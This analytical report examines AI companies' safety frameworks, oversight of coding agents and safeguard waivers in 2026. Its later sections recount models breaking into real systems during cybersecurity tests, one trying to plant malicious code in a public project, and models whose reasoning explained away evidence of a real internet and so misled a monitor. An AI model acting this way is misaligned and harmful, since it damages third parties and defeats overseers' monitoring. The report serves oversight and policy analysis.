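### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

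In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, there was no definitive evidence that it reached that level. OpenAI called the classification a "precautionary approach", as Fortune (2026) reported, and used its most extensive cybersecurity safeguards yet, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the more advanced capabilities.

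The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged within days that OpenAI had left out a different set of safeguards. These were meant to stop the model from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required them for any model at the High level. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that this interpretation was mistaken, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in its launch report. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

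The wording mattered because of SB 53, a Californian law that took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and prohibits misleading statements about their compliance. A developer may change its framework, but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore enforce the commitments in a company's framework, though the company chooses most of them itself.

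If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI broke its own rule and probably the law, but if OpenAI's reading is correct, the rule allowed it to make the judgement it did. OpenAI's clarification also comes close to changing the rule, since OpenAI published it at the same time as the model it excused. JCO likewise revised its written procedure to fit what workers were already doing, but it hid the revision from the regulator, whereas OpenAI published its interpretation for anyone to challenge.

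OpenAI's best argument is that it rated the model High as a precaution, without proof that it was. If a precautionary rating always requires every safeguard, developers have a reason to wait for proof before giving one. That is a good argument for writing the exception into the framework, which OpenAI could have done before the launch by adding little more than a paragraph, though critics might have objected.

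The exception may also have been short-lived. In July 2026 OpenAI faced questions about a model that had acted outside the company's control during testing. The Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the model had reached the Critical level, noting that it had operated independently for about a week. A company with such models can no longer rely on their inability to work alone. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed that the model had reached the Critical level, and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards in place before continuing.

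### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and published his reasons in The Atlantic. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Robinson complained about the pace of work at OpenAI but did not accuse the company of breaking a particular rule. In passages quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error, and that this method "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the models become more capable. He and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers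 like nuclear plants* quotes him attributing the recent mistakes to the "speed and flexibility with which people operate". Most of what he describes would therefore be judgements that the rules allowed, made by leaders who wanted to keep launching.

Frequent launches make an occasional bad judgement much more likely to matter. Imagine that one launch in 20 goes ahead when a careful reviewer would have stopped it, and that each decision is independent. The chance of at least one such launch in 12 is

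1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46.

Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow planning, so that inevitable human errors do not lead to disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in reactor or aircraft safety. The nuclear cases support his proposal but also show its limits, since a company in a hurry may weaken several layers at once, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse.

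OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also promised stronger security in its testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and better monitoring during training. Robinson knew the company's procedures unusually well, but one person's account cannot establish how often haste changed a decision. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, and some readers wanted departing employees to disclose their shareholdings, but neither point bears on whether he is right about the pace.

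### Anthropic and the factor of two

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes this definition from the version of the policy in force since July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

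The public version of the August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

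METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, saw both versions. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which was meant as an early warning.

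The measurement was too imprecise for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, using later data, put the acceleration at about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Like the Davis-Besse operators with their hard-to-read gauge in 1985, Anthropic could not easily tell whether it had crossed a threshold. But it had months to think, and its policy covered expected as well as observed acceleration. Its estimate was already almost 2 and better models were on the way, so it had good reason to expect the acceleration to reach 2.

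Anthropic first told investors, in its filing for a share sale, that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The August statement is best classed as a judgement that the rule allowed, made soon after the rule changed. The clearer fault was leaving the doubt out of the public version.

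The pressure at work is hard to identify. A company preparing to sell shares might prefer not to announce that it has crossed a danger threshold. But in September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly warning about this acceleration and calling on the industry to slow down.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published alongside the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since publishing a faster method could increase the danger that the threshold is meant to warn about. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Redaction also seems to depend on the subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in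 high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the same report for METR, and Anthropic removed nothing from it, although it had the right to block publication.

### Why nobody recorded an exception

| Case | Type of decision | Who decided | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Breach of a rule | Someone xAI did not name | Users noticed odd answers |
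| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Judgement the rules allowed | OpenAI | Users noticed the flattery; OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Breach or permitted judgement, depending on the reading | OpenAI | A watchdog questioned the missing safeguards |
| OpenAI's pace of launches | Judgement the rules allowed | OpenAI's leaders | An employee resigned and wrote about it |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report | Judgement under a recently changed rule | Anthropic | An evaluator saw the private version |

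None of these developers publicly invoked an authorised exception with a named approver and a time limit, comparable to a nuclear plant's bypass. An AI developer often doesn't need one because its framework is loose enough to permit what it wants to do. OpenAI could have declared such an exception, allowing GPT-5.3-Codex to go without certain safeguards for three months while the company revised its framework's wording. Critics would still have objected, but they would have known who had accepted the risk and when OpenAI would reconsider.

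Developers have a strong reason to keep their frameworks flexible. Reactors of one design may run for 40 years, while a new AI model can appear within months and have abilities that nobody had measured when the company wrote its rules. A fixed threshold may prove too strict, too lax or impossible to measure. Companies also learn from releases, as OpenAI did when it gave qualitative doubts more weight after GPT-4o. Learning this way is reasonable when a mistake does limited harm and the company can reverse it in three days, but much less so for a model that might break into other companies' systems.

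Rules can be flexible and still require a developer to publish any change, with reasons, before it trains or releases the model that would benefit from it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, partly does this. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, carry it out and keep it up to date. They must reassess it at least once a year, including whether they have kept to it, and record the reasons for any change. Unlike SB 53, the code also specifies much of what a framework has to contain, so a company has less freedom to set itself easy standards.

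### Decisions to slow down

Developers do sometimes hold back a release for safety reasons. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the week of Robinson's resignation, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that it holds models back when it needs to.

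On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

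These choices count against the idea that commercial pressure always prevails. They are also evidence about managers' willingness to lose output, which several safeguards at Davis-Besse depended on. But the delay is a single decision, and the people who made it could decide the opposite next time. The 14-day wait is more useful as a control because it applies to every new frontier model and anyone with the dates can check whether the company kept to it. It would be stronger if the company published those dates and needed outside agreement to shorten the wait.

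### Protection for people who report breaches

Outsiders can compare published documents, but they usually cannot see a skipped review or an ignored warning. SB 53 therefore protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The EU's code lists similar practices as signs of a healthy risk culture, including reminding staff of the whistleblowing policy every year and not retaliating against people who report concerns about serious risks to the authorities.

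SB 53 does not protect disclosures to a newspaper, and it excludes many employees whose main job is not safety. An engineer who sees a colleague change a prompt without review may not qualify for protection. To use the official channel, employees also need some confidence that the company will treat the disclosure as a report and not a leak.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why that confidence may be hard to build. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, the company dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. Nobody has shown that the researchers were reporting a danger, and a company must be able to protect its secrets. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to disclose everything, but argued that OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information justified such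 a severe step. Without an explanation, colleagues who discover a breach have to guess what they could be dismissed for disclosing.

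## People who approve AI agents' actions or switch off AI safeguards

Individual users and testers, not the leaders who approve a release, make many of the decisions about AI safeguards. An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as those for editing files or running commands on someone's computer. Developers often make the agent stop and ask before it does something that could cause damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked by default before running any command or changing any file, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

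A safety case that relied on these requests would make a human-based safety claim that the user will read each one and refuse the dangerous ones. The claim fails if the user approves a request without taking it in, or has told the agent to stop asking, a choice called a waiver here. Users of Claude Code can click "don't ask again", write rules that allow certain commands in advance, or skip all requests for a session. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, calls the last option unsafe in most situations. The setting's name includes the word "dangerously", so few people can choose it by accident.

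### Approving without reading

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of these requests are probably for routine commands that deserve approval, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes for a task, so they do refuse when a question seems worth reading.

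An experiment in the same article gives better evidence of inattention. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work with the agent, and partway through replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue explains only part of the result, since five out of six testers missed the command even when they were fresh. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They were also not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. The experiment did not test time pressure, so it cannot show how much worse people do in a hurry.

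Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most of the requests. That check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, about 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent of all the commands. The commands that the automated check missed were apparently also harder for people to spot. An analyst who multiplied the two failure rates as if they were independent would overestimate the protection added by a person checking what the software lets through.

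Specialists can also dismiss valid warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes staff who review the tasks its models train on. Automated monitors flag tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and a person decides what to do about each flag. By spring 2026, faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could fix them. Some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. The record would not show whether a reviewer had misjudged the task or had dismissed the flag just to clear the queue.

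### Choosing not to be asked

Users also often waive approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point skipped all requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with all requests turned off. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing commands in advance. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

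Experienced users are more likely to let an AI agent act without approving each step. The Greek Courier (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study from February that covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and those with at least 750 did so more than 40 per cent of the time, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Some of this increase may come from people adjusting the cautious default to suit themselves. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9 per cent of the time against 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That can be a sensible way to supervise, but stepping in is too late if the agent has already deleted something.

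Most of these waivers resemble authorised bypasses in which the approver is also the person who wants the work finished. They are not violations, because people working on their own computers set their own rules and the software openly offers the choice. A waiver becomes a violation if an employer requires the approval requests and an employee turns them off.

Inattention and waivers need different remedies. Fewer and clearer requests may help an inattentive user, but someone who has waived the requests never sees them. Waivers also matter more as the check improves. The formula for deliberate delay at Davis-Besse shows this, using the miss rates from the experiment and assuming that dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions:

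| Sessions with the check waived | Dangerous commands missed, person checking | Dangerous commands missed, automated check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 11% |
| 5% | 87% | 15% |
| 25% | 90% | 33% |
| 50% | 93% | 56% |

Waiving the check in a quarter of sessions triples the number of dangerous commands that get through when the check is automated, but hardly changes that number when a person does the checking, because the person was already missing most of them.

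Auto mode may reduce waivers because it interrupts people less. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted it because constant approval requests were pushing engineers towards skipping the checks altogether. ONR makes a similar point about unnecessary reactor trips. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But people who kept manual approval may have been doing different work, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

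### The tests that reached the real internet

Developers release their most capable models with filters that block help with hacking. Professional testers have to remove these filters to find out what a model could do if someone misused it, which is a better reason to switch off a safeguard than convenience. This bypass is authorised, and its safety depends on the remaining protections.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during such tests. Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, in its fuller assessment in September. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the filters, as is standard for this kind of test. It relied on isolation for protection, and the instructions told the models that they had no internet access. They did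 have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

Neither company discovered this until July. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections before the tests and monitoring them live would have helped.

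Switching off the filters removed a protection that would have worked. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it examined in depth. The safeguard that was supposed to remain did not exist.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the testers' account. A round of testing involves at least thousands of simulations, usually with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Irregular does not blame the schedule, but so short a turnaround cannot have left much time to check assumptions. In the case Irregular discusses most fully, staff had invented a company name for the exercise, and their background check missed a real website with the same name. According to Irregular, the problem was hard to see in the logs because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000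 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had written that they thought everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that account and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. This matters for anyone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning, because a new monitor that did so would have missed the most worrying incident. The model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the surroundings were simulated.

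### Two safeguards removed on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff deliberately switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access so that the models would have the same tools as a human attacker. In 10 of 122 runs in July 2026, a model took action against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

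With both safeguards gone, AISI was relying on the models' training to keep them within the task. It had not told them to stay away from real systems, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project. One of the last safeguards was the project's maintainer, who rejected the code and had never agreed to take part in the test. AISI found that no harm had resulted, but acknowledged that the outcome in several cases had depended on human vigilance.

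In AISI's October investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation to test how far anyone can rely on the model's training. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

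Nobody in these cases seems to have broken a rule by switching off the filters. The faults were in the surrounding conditions, which both organisations have since tightened. Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and now asks partners to keep such tests off the internet by default and to verify this before each one. Partners must also tell the model what is out of bounds and have a monitor that can end the run. Anthropic is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. AISI paused its highest-risk tests, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October after adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI's cybersecurity tests no longer have internet access as standard, according to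 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### What a claim about overseers would need

If a company argues that an agent is safe to use on its systems because employees supervise it, the argument has to cover the times when they choose not to.

The company needs a record of every waiver, showing who made it, why, and what the agent could reach at the time. This should take little work, because the software already stores users' rules and tracks which mode each session is in. For tests like Irregular's, the record should also state which other protection everyone is relying on and who has checked it. If the two companies had been required to fill in that entry together, they might have discovered that they disagreed about the internet connection.

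Someone without a stake in the deadline, such as the person responsible for the systems the agent might damage, should approve the waiver. This is practical only for waivers of a whole check, since nobody could give a second opinion on hundreds of individual commands a day. Administrators can already set the permission mode for everyone in a company, which gives the approver real control.

Each waiver should expire after a fixed time or when the model changes, whichever comes first. An expiry date alone might not have helped AISI if a much more capable model had arrived before then.

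The company should measure how often people waive the check and how often the check fails when they use it. It could measure the failure rate by planting harmless requests that look dangerous, as the research firm did. Suppose the company claims that no more than one dangerous command in five will get through. If its automated check misses 11 per cent of them, the claim holds only while people waive the check in fewer than about one session in ten. The claim would be false if people waived the check at the 25 per cent rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's ordinary requests.

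Finally, some safeguard has to keep working after the waiver. Under its strictest rules, auto mode is designed never to approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination, but a user can get round these rules by leaving auto mode. A sandbox, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, can limit the damage even if the user approves everything, as long as that user cannot disable it just as easily. Anthropic admits that sandboxes take work to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration. People in a hurry will be tempted to waive the sandbox too.

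### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Bypassing a reactor's protection is a distinct event, so a plant can require a supervisor to approve it. Users of AI agents may make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, most of them about harmless commands, and it would be unreasonable to treat each one like a reactor trip. However, the high numbers make it easier to measure how often people skip a check. One busy programmer might provide as many observations in a few days as a quarterly task at a power station would in decades.

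The measurements also go out of date much faster. Anthropic counted users' rules in June 2026, made auto mode the default for many new Claude Code sessions in August, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other apps. OpenAI released a new version of its equivalent check about a week before Anthropic published a comparison of the two. A company that measured its waiver rate in June would have had to measure it again by the autumn.

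Unlike a reactor, an AI agent also writes explanations of what it is doing, and these can mislead the person or monitor checking it. Part of the overseer's evidence therefore comes from the system being supervised. An agent's explanation may be wrong because that helps it get the task done, whereas a misleading gauge at a nuclear plant is wrong for unrelated reasons.

Most overseers also work without anything like a nuclear site licence. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop standards and is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Employers can set rules for their own staff and enforce them through the software's central settings. Someone who runs an agent at home can switch off every check without telling anyone, even if the agent has access to other people's data.
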